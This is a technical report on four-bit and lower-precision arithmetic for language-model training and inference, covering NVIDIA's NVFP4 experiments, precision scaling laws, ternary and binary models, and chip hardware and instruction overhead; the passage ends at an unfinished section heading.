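These exceptions reduce the gain in speed. On NVIDIA's GB200, each halving of the bits doubles the speed of multiplication. If 15 per cent of the linear layers' arithmetic stays in BF16 and the rest runs in four bits, the layers take 0.15 + 0.85/4, or about 36 per cent, of the time they would take in BF16. Running all of it in FP8 would take 50 per cent. Moving from eight bits to four therefore makes the linear layers about 1.4 times as fast, instead of twice as fast. On the later GB300, which runs four-bit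 multiplication six times as fast as BF16, the factor is about 1.7. Keeping the sensitive layers in FP8 instead of BF16, which NVIDIA also considers acceptable, would bring the gain closer to the full ratio between the chip's four-bit and eight-bit speeds.

### NVIDIA's ten-trillion-token experiment

NVIDIA tested the whole recipe by training a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and the same model in FP8. In this model, Mamba layers, which carry a fixed-size summary of the text so far, replace most of the attention layers. The NVFP4 version kept the first two and last eight of its 62 blocks of layers in BF16. Those ten blocks contain 16 per cent of the model's linear layers.

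For most of the training run, the NVFP4 model's loss was less than 1 per cent above the FP8 model's. The gap widened to slightly over 1.5 per cent near the end, as the software made smaller corrections to the model's weights. The two models' benchmark scores hardly differed, except in coding.

| Benchmark | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.4 | 76.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 62.6 | 62.6 |
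| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.1 | 92.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.3 | 81.5 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 59.9 | 57.4 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 59.1 | 55.9 |

NVIDIA suspects that noise explains the coding results, and later evidence makes this plausible. The average coding score fell by 4.8 per cent of its value. In 2026, NVIDIA researchers trained two other models three times each with the same recipe, and the coding averages varied between runs by 5.6 and 6.8 per cent. With this much noise, the table can't rule out a small real loss of ability.

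A developer who wants the lowest loss can finish the run in higher precision. Switching the forward pass to BF16 for the last 18 per cent of training cut the gap in loss from 1.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, with only about 6 per cent of the computation done in higher precision.

NVIDIA ran both finished models in BF16 for the benchmarks, so the scores show the effect of training in four bits but not of running a model in four bits. The report covers accuracy and does not measure how much time the four-bit run saved.

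### Larger models

NVIDIA has since used the method for much larger models. These are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion weights, of which 12 billion are used for each token. NVIDIA trained it on 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4.

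By the end of that run, the gradients for 7 per cent of the weights were exactly zero. To find out why, NVIDIA trained a smaller model for a trillion tokens in both NVFP4 and BF16, and found about three times as many zero gradients with NVFP4. Many of the BF16 gradients were below 10⁻¹², so the weights that lost their updates in NVFP4 would mostly have received very small ones. NVIDIA also tried switching the large model to MXFP8 before the final phase. This improved the loss but produced no lasting gain on any benchmark, and NVIDIA completed the run in NVFP4.

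*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the method to 550 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens. For comparison, NVIDIA took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched them to BF16 and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. The average gap in loss between the copies and the four-bit model was below 0.4 per cent, which is encouraging. But the copies had already trained on trillions of tokens in four bits, and NVIDIA didn't train a second model of this size in BF16 from the start. The gap to such a model could be larger.

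Training also diverged twice. NVIDIA traced the first failure, at about 8 trillion tokens, to the running totals of the output layer's gradients. Engineers had switched these from FP32 to BF16 to save communication time, and small contributions were getting lost. Switching back fixed it. NVIDIA never found the cause of the second failure, at about 16 trillion tokens. Four-bit arithmetic was probably not the immediate cause, because training continued to diverge after a switch to BF16. The company went back to an earlier copy of the model, began reducing the size of the corrections sooner than planned and shortened the run.

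### Which techniques matter

By 2026 there were several competing recipes for NVFP4 training, most tested only on small models and short runs. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared the components of these recipes in the same software. They trained an 8-billion-weight model without experts and a 30-billion-weight MoE model on up to one trillion tokens, with BF16 versions as the baseline.

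They began with NVIDIA's 2025 recipe and changed one part after another. First they replaced the square weight blocks with rows of 16, rounding the weights a second time for the backward pass. Then they enlarged the Hadamard transforms and applied them to both backward multiplications, with new random signs throughout training. Next they replaced stochastic rounding of gradients with MS-EDEN, which combines random mixing with a small correction to each block's scale factor. MS-EDEN also removes bias on average, but its individual errors are smaller. For the other numbers they adopted Four Over Six, which chooses between two scale factors for each block so that its largest number becomes either 6 or 4, whichever gives the smaller error.

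Every change lowered the loss, and the largest improvement came with MS-EDEN and Four Over Six in the backward pass. The combined recipe, "Mosaic", had a gap to BF16 of just under 0.81 per cent on the MoE model and 1.2 per cent on the other, which are 0.36 and 0.24 percentage points smaller than the 2025 recipe's gaps. Repeated runs differed by less than 0.07 per cent, so the improvement in loss is real. Its practical value is less certain. Only two of the twelve benchmark comparisons favoured Mosaic by more than the noise, and the other ten were within it.

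None of this removed the need for higher-precision layers. The 8-billion-weight model diverged after 300 billion tokens even under Mosaic when every linear layer was in NVFP4, although a close variant of the recipe had worked without higher-precision layers on small models and short runs. On the MoE model, the different backward-pass techniques gave indistinguishable results once the last 15 per cent of the network was in BF16. Keeping some layers in higher precision therefore seems to matter more than the choice of rounding method.

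Agrusa and colleagues also found that the ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. This is a reason to distrust short experiments, including AMD's two-billion-token comparison of MXFP4 and NVFP4. Agrusa and colleagues studied only medium-sized language models and a single format, and they say they don't know whether their conclusions hold for larger production runs, other kinds of data, other four-bit formats or the training that follows pretraining.

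### Storing in four bits and multiplying in four bits

A "four-bit model" may have only its weights stored in four bits. The chip reads these weights from memory, converts them to 8 or 16 bits and multiplies them by activations at that precision. This reduces memory traffic, which speeds up decode for small batches, and it doesn't require four-bit multipliers. To multiply in four bits, the chip needs four-bit activations as well. Multiplying in four bits raises the arithmetic rate, which Jokar notes is useful mainly in prefill and with large batches.

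Activations are harder to round than weights. Weights don't change once they are rounded, so a developer can take hours to round them well. The chip has to round new activations for every token, and activations have worse outliers. Khaki and colleagues measured the difference on two finished models, using plain rounding to Rubin's four-bit format. AIME is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

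| Model and test | 16 bits | Only weights in 4 bits | Weights and activations in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, AIME | 87.8 | 71.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, GPQA | 77.1 | 76.8 | 72.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, AIME | 87.8 | 86.7 | 78.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, GPQA | 59.9 | 60.8 | 52.7 |

Four-bit activations lower the score by several points in every row, in addition to any loss from four-bit weights. However, plain rounding is the least favourable case. With AWQ, a method that uses sample data to protect the most important weights, Qwen3.5-4B scored 76.7 on AIME with only its weights in four bits and 80.0 with both weights and activations in four bits. There is no obvious reason why rounding more numbers should help, so differences of a few points on this test probably mean little.

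The same researchers recovered some of the lost accuracy by storing each group of activations as the sum of two sparse sets of four-bit numbers, where the second set can correct errors in the first. Without AWQ, this raised Qwen3.5-4B's AIME score from 58.9 to 67.8. The multiplications still ran in four bits, but each activation took up 6.5 bits instead of 4.5 because of the extra scale factors and position markers.

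### Which models and chips use four bits

Several large open models were released in four-bit form in 2025 and 2026. Little is publicly known about the formats that developers of the leading closed models use.

| Model | Year | Use of four bits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b and 120b | 2025 | Expert weights stored in MXFP4 |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 Thinking | 2025 | Expert weights stored as four-bit integers |
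| NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra | 2026 | Most linear layers pretrained in NVFP4, with an NVFP4 version for running |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | Expert weights in MXFP4, and some attention arithmetic in FP4 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 2026 | Released in NVFP4 |

Of the models in this table, only the Nemotron 3 models are known to have been pretrained in four bits. Their master weights stay in high precision, so even this pretraining doesn't produce four-bit models. NVIDIA publishes the models in BF16 and rounds them again to make the NVFP4 versions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, a 2026 report on the successor models, also lists both BF16 and NVFP4 versions.

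According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek introduced four bits later in the process, using quantisation-aware training after pretraining so that the model could adapt to the rounding. At each step the software rounds the master weights of the experts to MXFP4, then converts the result to FP8 for multiplication. The gradients then update the master weights as if no rounding had taken place. DeepSeek chose the experts because they take up much of the memory. It also multiplies in FP4 in the part of attention that selects which earlier tokens to read.

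The same model can use four bits in different ways on different systems. NVIDIA ran gpt-oss-120b with MXFP4 weights and eight-bit activations when it measured the model's speed for *Nemotron 3 Super*. AMD's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-MXFP4*, a version of DeepSeek's larger model for AMD chips, uses MXFP4 for both the weights and the activations of the experts. AMD left everything else, including attention, at its original precision.

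NVIDIA's Blackwell chips multiply in both MXFP4 and NVFP4. Its successor, Rubin, also supports four-bit arithmetic, with its own scale factors. AMD's MI350 and MI355 support MXFP4, but the older MI300X doesn't. The AMD team that trained in MXFP4 used the MI300X, so it had to simulate the format by rounding numbers to four bits and multiplying them in higher precision. Its results therefore show the effect on accuracy but not on speed. Google and Huawei have also announced four-bit arithmetic for their newest chips, the TPU 8 and the Ascend 950.

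Amazon's Trainium3 also supports MXFP4, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025), but a chip can support a four-bit format without running it faster than an eight-bit one. Amazon has said that its next chip, Trainium4, will be at least six times as fast as Trainium3 in FP4 and three times as fast in FP8. If Trainium4 runs four-bit arithmetic twice as fast as eight-bit, as most chips do, those targets imply that Trainium3 runs both at about the same speed. Using four bits on Trainium3 would then save memory but not speed up the arithmetic.

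Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027*. Diamant (2026) says in *AWS Trainium4 delivers the full value of 4-bit AI* that the chip will have circuits for trellis coding, in which the value of each code depends on the codes before it, so a four-bit code can stand for more than sixteen values across a sequence. Amazon puts the resulting precision at 98 per cent of the theoretical limit, which would leave very little to gain from better four-bit formats.

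## How far precision can fall

If four-bit formats are already close to their theoretical limit, as Amazon's figure suggests, any large further gain from precision must come from using fewer bits. Models usually get worse gradually as precision falls, rather than failing outright at a particular number of bits, and a developer can compensate by adding weights. The practical floor is therefore the precision below which the extra weights require more memory and computation than the shorter numbers save. Estimates of that floor have fallen from seven or eight bits in 2024 to about four for arithmetic and one to three for stored weights.

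### The effective number of weights

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. The largest had 1.7 billion weights, and the longest runs used 26 billion tokens. They found that a model trained in low precision behaves like a smaller model trained in high precision. In their formula, a model with N weights has an effective number of weights

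N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

where P_w, P_a and P_kv are the bits used for weights, activations and the KV cache, and each γ is a fitted constant for how sensitive that part is. Each bracket is close to 1 when there are plenty of bits and drops quickly when there are few. The loss after training on D tokens is then

L = A / N_eff^α + B / D^β + E

where A, B, E, α and β are also fitted constants. This is the usual scaling law for language models, with N_eff in place of N.

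The full fit also has a small offset in each exponent. With the published constants and offsets, the brackets at four bits are 0.70 for the weights, 0.33 for the activations and 0.83 for the KV cache. Their product is 0.19, so a four-bit model with one billion weights performs like a high-precision model with 190 million. Matching a high-precision model with one billion weights would take 5.2 billion four-bit weights. If compute is proportional to the number of weights times the number of bits, the four-bit model needs 5.2 × 4/16 = 1.3 times as much as the 16-bit one. At eight bits, 1.2 billion weights are enough, and the model needs 0.6 times as much compute as the 16-bit one.

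On this reckoning, the best precision is the one with the most effective weights per bit.

| Bits for all three parts | Effective share of the weights | Share divided by bits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.062 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.103 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.106 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.048 |

Kumar and colleagues estimated that the best precision for training is seven to eight bits, whatever the computing budget. They concluded that 16-bit training was wasteful and that the push to lower precision might have to stop before going below four bits. They found one exception: if a developer fixes the model's size in advance and uses a growing computing budget to train on more data, the best precision rises slowly.

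They also warned that the constants depend on the experimental set-up and that changes to the model can close much of the gap. In the example, rounding the activations causes most of the damage, so that is where there was room for improvement. In these experiments a whole table of activations shared one scale factor, so a single outlier could make the other values less precise. The weights had a separate factor for each channel (a row or column of the table). Activations were still more sensitive than weights when both were scaled equally finely, but no study of this kind had yet tried block scaling.

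### Whether more data makes rounding worse

Kumar and colleagues also rounded the weights of models after training them in 16 bits. The damage grew with the number of training tokens per weight, and beyond a certain point further training made the rounded model worse. They found the same pattern with three rounding methods. They tentatively suggest that a model trained on more data packs more information into its weights, so an error of a given size destroys more of it. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) summarises research by Ouyang and others, who likewise found that fully trained models lose more from low-bit rounding than undertrained ones. Developers now train well past the roughly 20 tokens per weight that would give the lowest loss for a given training budget, and Llama-3 8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per weight.

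For models trained in low precision from the start, the 2024 formula has no such effect. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025) adds one. Its fit comes from 366 training runs, mostly of models with 41 to 679 million weights on 10 to 100 billion tokens. In this law, low precision increases the loss by

penalty = (D^β / N^α) × log₂(block size) / [γ × (exponent bits + 0.5)^δ × (mantissa bits + 0.5)^ν]

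where the constants are again fitted. More data reduces the ordinary part of the loss but increases the penalty. There is therefore a critical data size, beyond which additional data makes the model worse. For a model with one billion weights, the law puts it at 1,730 trillion tokens in BF16, 27 trillion in FP8 and only 0.4 trillion in FP4.

The best precision therefore rises very slowly with the computing budget. It stays between four and eight bits as the budget grows ten-billion-fold, from 10²¹ to 10³¹ operations.

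NVIDIA's ten-trillion-token experiment allows a rough check of the predicted penalty. For a model with 12 billion weights and NVFP4's blocks of 16, the law's published constants give a critical data size of about 1.2 trillion tokens, an eighth of what NVIDIA used. At 10 trillion tokens they predict a loss about 5 per cent higher than in FP8, but NVIDIA measured slightly over 1.5 per cent. NVIDIA's penalty was smaller even though it rounded more of the calculation, since the experiments behind the law did not round the activations in the forward pass. However, those experiments used none of the protections in NVIDIA's recipe. The critical data size therefore seems to apply to plain rounding, and a better recipe can raise it considerably. It may still exist with such a recipe, because the gap widened towards the end of NVIDIA's run, although the smaller corrections to the weights at that stage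 could also explain this.

### Four bits for weights and activations

In *QuEST*, Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the estimate of effective weights with a better training method. In the forward pass, the method mixes the weights and activations with a Hadamard transform, which makes their distribution close to a bell curve, then rounds them to the evenly spaced grid with the smallest average error for a bell curve. The backward pass runs in 16 bits and discards gradients for numbers with a large rounding error, because a gradient calculated at the rounded value is a poor guide to how the original value should change.

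The models had between 30 million and 800 million weights, and most runs used 100 training tokens per weight. The method trained models stably even with one-bit weights and activations, although the resulting models were of little use.

| Bits for weights and activations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective share of the weights | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
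| Share divided by bits | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The optimum is now four bits. At that precision, the 2024 constants give an effective share of only 0.23 for weights and activations together, excluding the KV cache, so the new estimate is three times the earlier one. The two studies used different data and models, but a difference this large suggests that crude rounding was a large part of the reason the earlier optimum was seven to eight bits.

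Four bits is optimal here for a developer who wants to keep running costs down and has as much training data as the model can use. QuEST does little to cut training costs, since the backward pass stays in 16 bits. In comparisons between models of equal size in memory, the low-precision model also trained on more data. A four-bit model with 400 million weights trained on 40 billion tokens, while the 16-bit model, with 100 million weights, trained on 10 billion. Four-bit training suits a company that will serve a model to many users for a long time, but a company short of training data would gain less from it.

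The calculation also assumes that halving the bits halves the time needed to run the model. In practice, four-bit arithmetic made prefill only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as BF16 for the 800-million-weight model on a consumer GPU. Individual layers of the sizes found in a seven-billion-weight model ran 2.3 to 3.9 times as fast, so larger models should come closer to the assumption.

Panferov and colleagues also tried rounding only the weights. Two bits then gave the lowest loss for a given model size, and one bit did about as well as three.

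### Fewer than four bits for the weights alone

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) at Meta studied this case in more detail in *ParetoQ*. They further trained finished models of up to eight billion weights with the weights rounded and the activations left in high precision. Starting from a finished model worked better than rounding from the first step. In a test with a fixed total of 100 billion training tokens, the best result came from using about 90 per cent of them in full precision and the rest with rounding.

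Three-bit and four-bit models recovered almost all of their original accuracy after about 10 billion tokens of further training, which changed their weights by 10 to 20 per cent. Models with two bits or fewer needed about 30 billion tokens, changed their weights by about 40 per cent and never fully recovered. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that at three bits or more, further training only has to compensate for rounding errors, while at two bits or fewer the model has to learn new internal representations.

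Their results for LLaMA-3 8B, averaged over five common-sense reasoning tests, were as follows.

| Weights | Average score |
|---|---|
| 16 bits | 74.6 |
| 2 bits | 71.2 |
| Ternary (three values) | 69.0 |
| 1 bit | 64.1 |

Accuracy drops with each reduction in precision, but a two-bit model can have twice as many weights as a four-bit model in the same memory. With memory held equal, ternary, two-bit and three-bit models did about equally well and generally beat four-bit models, while binary models did worse. For example, a two-bit model with one billion weights scored 1.8 points higher than a four-bit model with 600 million, and used less memory.

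Liu and colleagues argue that earlier scaling laws gave misleading results below four bits because they treated the training schedule and the rounding rule as minor details. With two bits, the rounding rule has a large effect. A grid of −2, −1, 0 and 1 has only one positive value, whereas −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 has two positive and two negative values. The best earlier method of training LLaMA-3 8B with two-bit weights scored 65.5, nearly six points below their method. A scaling law fitted to the older method would have attributed that gap to low precision.

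This explains only part of the disagreement with the 2024 optimum, because ParetoQ never rounds activations. If the activations and the KV cache stay in high precision, only the first bracket of the 2024 formula matters. Its constants then put the peak in effective weights per bit at a little under three bits, just below the lowest precision that Kumar and colleagues tested. Much of the apparent conflict between "seven to eight bits" and "two bits" therefore comes from which values the researchers rounded.

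### Ternary and binary models

BitNet is the best-known example of training language models with only two or three possible values per weight. The first version, from 2023, had binary weights, and BitNet b1.58, from 2024, had ternary weights of −1, 0 and 1. The 1.58 is approximately log₂ 3, the number of bits needed to distinguish three values. As *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B* (2026) explains, BitNet trains with low-bit weights instead of converting a finished model. A 2025 version had two billion weights and was trained on four trillion tokens.

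The BitNet b1.58 paper reported that ternary models could match 16-bit ones. Liu and colleagues object that the 16-bit models in the comparison were weaker than current ones. BitNet models also need more than one or two bits for their activations. One variant, BitNet a4.8, combines ternary weights with a mix of four-bit and eight-bit activations.

In *1-Bit Wonder*, Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) report what appears to be the largest published test of one-bit weights in a model trained that way almost from the start. They trained three models on the same 150 billion tokens and chose the sizes so that each model's weights took up about 7.8 gigabytes. In the two low-precision models, they began rounding the weights after 1,000 steps, using values chosen to fit the weights' actual distribution rather than an evenly spaced grid. Each group of 64 weights shares a scale factor, which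 adds a quarter of a bit per weight.

| Test | 4 billion weights, 16 bits | 12 billion weights, 4 bits | 31 billion weights, 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 12.8 | 15.2 | 18.3 |
| MBPP (coding) | 19.0 | 26.4 | 30.0 |

The one-bit model beat the four-bit model on nine of the twelve tests, including three of the four above. Reducing precision from 16 bits to 4 gives most of the improvement, and the next reduction adds much less.

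The comparison also favours the one-bit model in two ways. First, the two models use the same memory and training data, but the one-bit model has 31 billion weights to the four-bit model's 12 billion, so it needs about 2.6 times as much arithmetic per token. Second, 150 billion training tokens is only about five per weight for the one-bit model, compared with about 12 for the four-bit model. Undertrained models tolerate rounding better, so a one-bit model trained for as long as commercial models might lose its lead. Binary weights may have done badly in ParetoQ partly because it started from heavily trained models, and partly because it used coarser scaling, with one factor per channel.

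Maskey and colleagues also fitted the 2024 formula to their own smaller runs and concluded that the lowest stable precision is best for a given amount of memory. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a formula of this shape always makes the fewest bits optimal. With only the weights rounded and no offset, the effective share divided by bits is (1 − e^(−P/γ))/P, which rises as P falls for any value of γ. Support for the conclusion therefore has to come from the benchmark results.

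The largest gains from one-bit weights are in memory. For a single user, the one-bit model produced 61 tokens a second on a GPU, compared with 79 for the four-bit model, because the chip had to unpack the weights to 16 bits and do more arithmetic. At a batch size of 256, multiplication with rounded weights was no longer faster than in plain BF16.

Companies have also converted finished models of similar size. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (July 2026) introduced ternary and binary versions of Qwen3.6 27B, an open model from China. In both versions, each group of 128 weights shares a 16-bit scale factor, which adds an eighth of a bit per weight, for a total of 1.71 bits per ternary weight and 1.125 per binary weight. The original takes up about 54 gigabytes, a good four-bit version takes up 18, and the ternary version takes up 5.9. The binary version takes up 3.9, which is small enough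 for a phone.

PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* followed in September with a ternary version of Qwen3.8 27B that, by the company's own measurements, keeps 98.2 per cent of the original's benchmark performance. Cornelißen's *Bonsai 2 27B* (2026) reports that the first outside tests were less favourable. PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* announced the latest version, which is the same size, on 24 November.

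*Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) cites another ternary model, Maple, which has 20 billion weights and uses one billion of them for each token. All these models are far smaller than Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-weight model that NVIDIA pretrained in four bits. There is therefore good evidence that ternary and binary weights work in models with around 30 billion weights, but little evidence that they work at the scale of the leading models.

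### Why the estimates differ

The published optima answer different questions, as the next table shows.

| Study | What the researchers rounded | Training | What they held fixed | Best precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Weights, activations and KV cache | From scratch | Training computation | 7–8 bits |
| *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* | Weights, and activations in the backward pass | From scratch | Training computation | 4–8 bits |
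| Panferov and colleagues | Weights and activations | From scratch | Cost of running the model | 4 bits |
| Panferov and colleagues | Weights | From scratch | Model size | 2 bits |
| Liu and colleagues | Weights | Conversion of a finished model | Model size | Ternary to 3 bits |
| Maskey and colleagues | Weights | Almost from scratch | Memory for weights | 1 bit |

The optimal precision depends most on whether activations are rounded as well as weights. Every study that rounded only weights found an optimum below four bits, while none that also rounded activations did. The optimum also depends on what the researchers held fixed. If they fixed memory, a one-bit model could have four times as many weights as a four-bit one, and the extra arithmetic was ignored. That comparison suits a phone or single-user decode, but not training, prefill or large-batch decode, where arithmetic is the main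 constraint.

Converting a trained model to low precision takes much less compute than training a new model, and ParetoQ found that it also gives better accuracy. But after long training in high precision, the model's weights already hold a lot of information, which makes very low precision harder to reach.

These are all curves fitted to experiments. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) notes that the understanding of low-precision scaling is still mostly empirical, and begins to develop a theory for a much simpler kind of model. No theory yet gives a minimum precision for language models.

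### How much a weight can hold

Measurements of how much a model can memorise might seem to provide such a minimum. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies whose information content they could calculate exactly. Well-trained models stored about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. Rounding the finished weights to eight bits made no difference to this capacity, but rounding them to four bits reduced it considerably. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings and estimated that they could memorise about 3.6 bits per weight.

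A weight stored in one bit can't hold two bits of information. If a 16-bit model has two bits of facts in each weight, a binary model with the same number of weights must lose at least half of those facts. The measurements also fit the general pattern of the scaling laws, because a weight that holds two to four bits of information has plenty of spare capacity at 16 or 8 bits and very little at 4.

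But this sets a minimum for a model's total memory rather than for its precision. Two billion one-bit weights can hold as many facts as one billion two-bit weights, and a developer can choose either. The estimates also depend on the training method, and they cover memorised facts rather than skills such as reasoning.

PrismML's ternary model illustrates the difference. If each weight can hold two bits of knowledge, the original model's 27 billion weights could hold about 6.8 gigabytes of facts, but the ternary model takes up only 5.9 gigabytes in total. If it keeps 98 per cent of the original's performance, then either the original held fewer facts than it could, or the benchmarks hardly test the rarer facts that the ternary model has lost. The second explanation is quite likely, because benchmarks cover a tiny fraction of what a model has memorised.

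### Chips that multiply below four bits

In early 2025 Panferov and colleagues noted that hardware supported multiplication only down to four bits. Liu and colleagues asked for two-bit integers in NVIDIA's tensor cores. The newer AI chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Huawei and Amazon also appear to stop at four bits. Amazon's plan to add trellis coding to Trainium4 suggests that the company expects to stay with four bits for a while.

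Some chips have used precisions below four bits. NVIDIA's A100, from 2020, had a one-bit mode, but the company left it out of the tensor-core formats it listed for the H100. Taalas used a mixture of three-bit and six-bit weights in its hard-wired Llama chip, but has said that its next generation will use standard four-bit formats.

One reason may be that low-bit weights alone save little arithmetic. Multiplying by a ternary weight means adding the activation, subtracting it or skipping it, which needs no real multiplier. But if the activation has eight bits, the circuit still has to handle all eight, whereas multiplying two FP4 numbers takes only four one-bit products. The circuit also needs an accumulator, which already takes up much of a four-bit circuit.

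A cheaper option is to store the weights in one or two bits and unpack them on the chip before an ordinary four-bit or eight-bit multiplication. PrismML's models already work roughly this way, and *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* points users to modified versions of standard software that contain the necessary code. A small unpacking circuit would remove the overhead that slowed Maskey and colleagues' one-bit model. Ternary weights are awkward to pack because three possible values don't fill a whole number of bits. Liu and colleagues therefore prefer plain two-bit weights, which were also faster than four-bit weights at equal accuracy in their CPU tests.

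### How many halvings remain

Precision fell from 16 bits to 4 in two halvings. Only two more are possible, to 2 bits and then 1, because a chip can't multiply numbers shorter than one bit. If each doubled peak speed, as the earlier halvings usually did, the total gain would again be a factor of four, equivalent to about 4.6 years of progress at constant precision.

A factor of four is an upper limit, because lower precision also makes each weight less useful. The next table shows the factor by which each halving of precision multiplies the effective number of weights per bit. A value of 2 means the model loses nothing from the halving, and a value below 1 means the halving does more harm than good. The first column uses the effective shares from QuEST, and the second uses the formula that Maskey and colleagues fitted, including a quarter of a bit for scale factors below 16 bits.

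| Halving | Weights and activations | Weights only |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 8 bits | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 8 to 4 bits | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 to 2 bits | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 to 1 bit | 0.25 | 1.15 |

With the methods tested so far, reducing the precision of arithmetic below four bits brings no useful gain. Two-bit arithmetic would match four-bit arithmetic only if the effective share at two bits rose from 0.16 to 0.35. It could, since better methods tripled the estimate for four bits within a few months, but merely matching four-bit arithmetic would not justify building a two-bit chip. For stored weights, the gains continue below four bits but become small. Going from 16 bits to 4 multiplied the effective weights that fit into a given memory by about 2.7, while going from 4 bits to 1 would multiply them by only about 1.5.

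## What specialisation gains beyond lower precision

Cutting precision further can make arithmetic only a little faster, so most further gains from specialisation would have to come from other parts of the chip. GPUs already have matrix units, which do the same work as the multiplier grid in a TPU. A more specialised chip can still use less energy to control those units and move data to them, but the saving on control is small, probably about 20 per cent. Moving less data, or moving it faster, offers a much larger gain, especially in decode, but programmable chips can get much of that gain too.

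### Instruction overhead

A programmable chip spends energy on each instruction before it does any arithmetic. It has to fetch the instruction from memory, decode it to find out which circuits to use, and read the input numbers from small on-chip stores called registers. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, gave an extreme example in his talk *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). A complex CPU uses about 250 picojoules (pJ) per instruction, while adding two 16-bit integers takes 0.032 pJ, so 99.99 per cent of the energy is overhead.

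Chips reduce this overhead by doing more arithmetic per instruction. Dally compared four GPU instructions, each with about 30 pJ of overhead on the old 45-nanometre process.

| Instruction | What it computes | Energy of the arithmetic | Overhead relative to the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFMA | One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 pJ | 2,000% |
| HDP4A | A sum of four products | 6 pJ | 500% |
| HMMA | A product of two small 16-bit matrices | 110 pJ | 27% |
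| IMMA | A product of two small integer matrices | 160 pJ | 19% |

(Dally's slides give 22 and 16 per cent for the two matrix instructions, apparently as shares of the total energy instead of the arithmetic.)

Multiplying two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiply-adds, which together use about 110 pJ before overhead. Including overhead, each multiply-add would use 31.5 pJ if it had its own HFMA instruction. A single HMMA instruction for all 64 reduces this to about 2.2 pJ each, roughly 14 times less.

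A chip with no instructions could save only the remaining 30 pJ of overhead, which would make it 1.27 times as efficient as a GPU running HMMA, or 1.19 times as efficient as one running IMMA. On current GPUs the overhead is lower, at about 11 per cent.

According to MIT Technology Review's *The next AI explosion will be defined by the chips we build* (2019), Dally said that chips designed for one task could be as much as 20 per cent more efficient than GPUs at the same performance. NVIDIA sells GPUs, so Dally had a reason to play down the advantage of dedicated chips, but these energy figures support him on instruction overhead.

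### Where NVIDIA's thousandfold gain came from

Dally's talk also breaks down the growth in the inference speed of a single NVIDIA chip, which rose from about 4 trillion operations a second in 2012 to 4,000 trillion with the H100.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Number formats (from 32 bits to 8) | 16 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing (from 28 nanometres to 5) | 2.5 |
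| Sparsity | 2 |

The four factors multiply to 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, manufacturing accounts for about 13 per cent of the growth, and various kinds of specialisation account for most of the rest.

The split between the other sources is only rough. The factor of 16 for number formats would fit if a fourfold cut in bits made a chip 16 times faster, in line with the size of a multiplier, which shrinks with the square of the number of bits. But halving the bits has usually only doubled a chip's speed, which would give a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 4 would then probably come from the larger number of multipliers.

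Whatever the exact split, the largest gains can't be repeated. Complex instructions can't bring another factor of 12.5 when the overhead they reduce is now only 11 to 27 per cent of the arithmetic. A later version of the slides, which the National Academies published, extends the chart to the B200, a Blackwell GPU with five times the speed of the H100. Going from eight bits to four contributed a factor of 2, adding a second die another 2, and manufacturing about 1.2. Multiplied together, these make 4.8, which leaves little of the fivefold gain for better instructions to explain.

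The later slides also give a twelve-year gain of 1,250 times in energy efficiency, compared with 5,000 times in speed. The remaining factor of four in speed came from chips that draw more power.

### How much a dedicated chip could add

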